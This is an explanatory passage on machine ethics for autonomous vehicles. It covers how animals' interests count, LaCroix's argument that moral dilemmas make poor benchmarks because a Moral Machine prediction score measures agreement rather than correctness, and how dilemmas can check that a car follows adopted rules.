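Adults may protect babies well enough even though babies do not vote, but animals have much weaker safeguards. Every voter was once a baby, many have children, and the law gives children rights that a majority can't easily remove. The argument that people deserve a say in the risks they face supports letting them decide how to share those risks among themselves, but not how much harm to impose on animals. To set a dog's value, designers would need some argument about what the dog loses, even if estimates of that loss are uncertain.

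### Dilemmas as tests

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that testing a machine against people's collected answers to moral dilemmas misuses the dilemmas. Such a test is a benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with a measure of success. In a benchmark for recognizing animals, the answer "dog" is right if the picture shows a dog, but a moral dilemma has no such agreed answer. Philosophers invented the trolley and footbridge cases to find out what our judgements depend on by varying one feature at a time, not to list correct decisions.

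The neural network predicted 77.4% of the decisions that visitors made on the Moral Machine website. This figure measures how often it agreed with those visitors, not how often it made the morally right choice. If most visitors were wrong about a case, making a better moral decision would lower the network's score.

LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have other uses in machine ethics. Some researchers who run dilemma experiments claim similarly limited uses for them. Sütfeld and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such studies can supply initial values but are not meant as a blueprint for a car's behaviour. Kallioinen and colleagues use dilemmas to find conflicts between values, such as whether fewer deaths overall would be acceptable if more of the dead were pedestrians. Such conflicts will arise across a fleet even if no car ever has to choose between two people.

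Dilemmas can also test whether a car follows a rule that people have adopted for other reasons. If the rule is that a car must accept damage to property to prevent injury, engineers can simulate a fence and a pedestrian and check which one the car hits. The rule determines the correct answer, which would be the same even if most people surveyed had chosen to save the fence.
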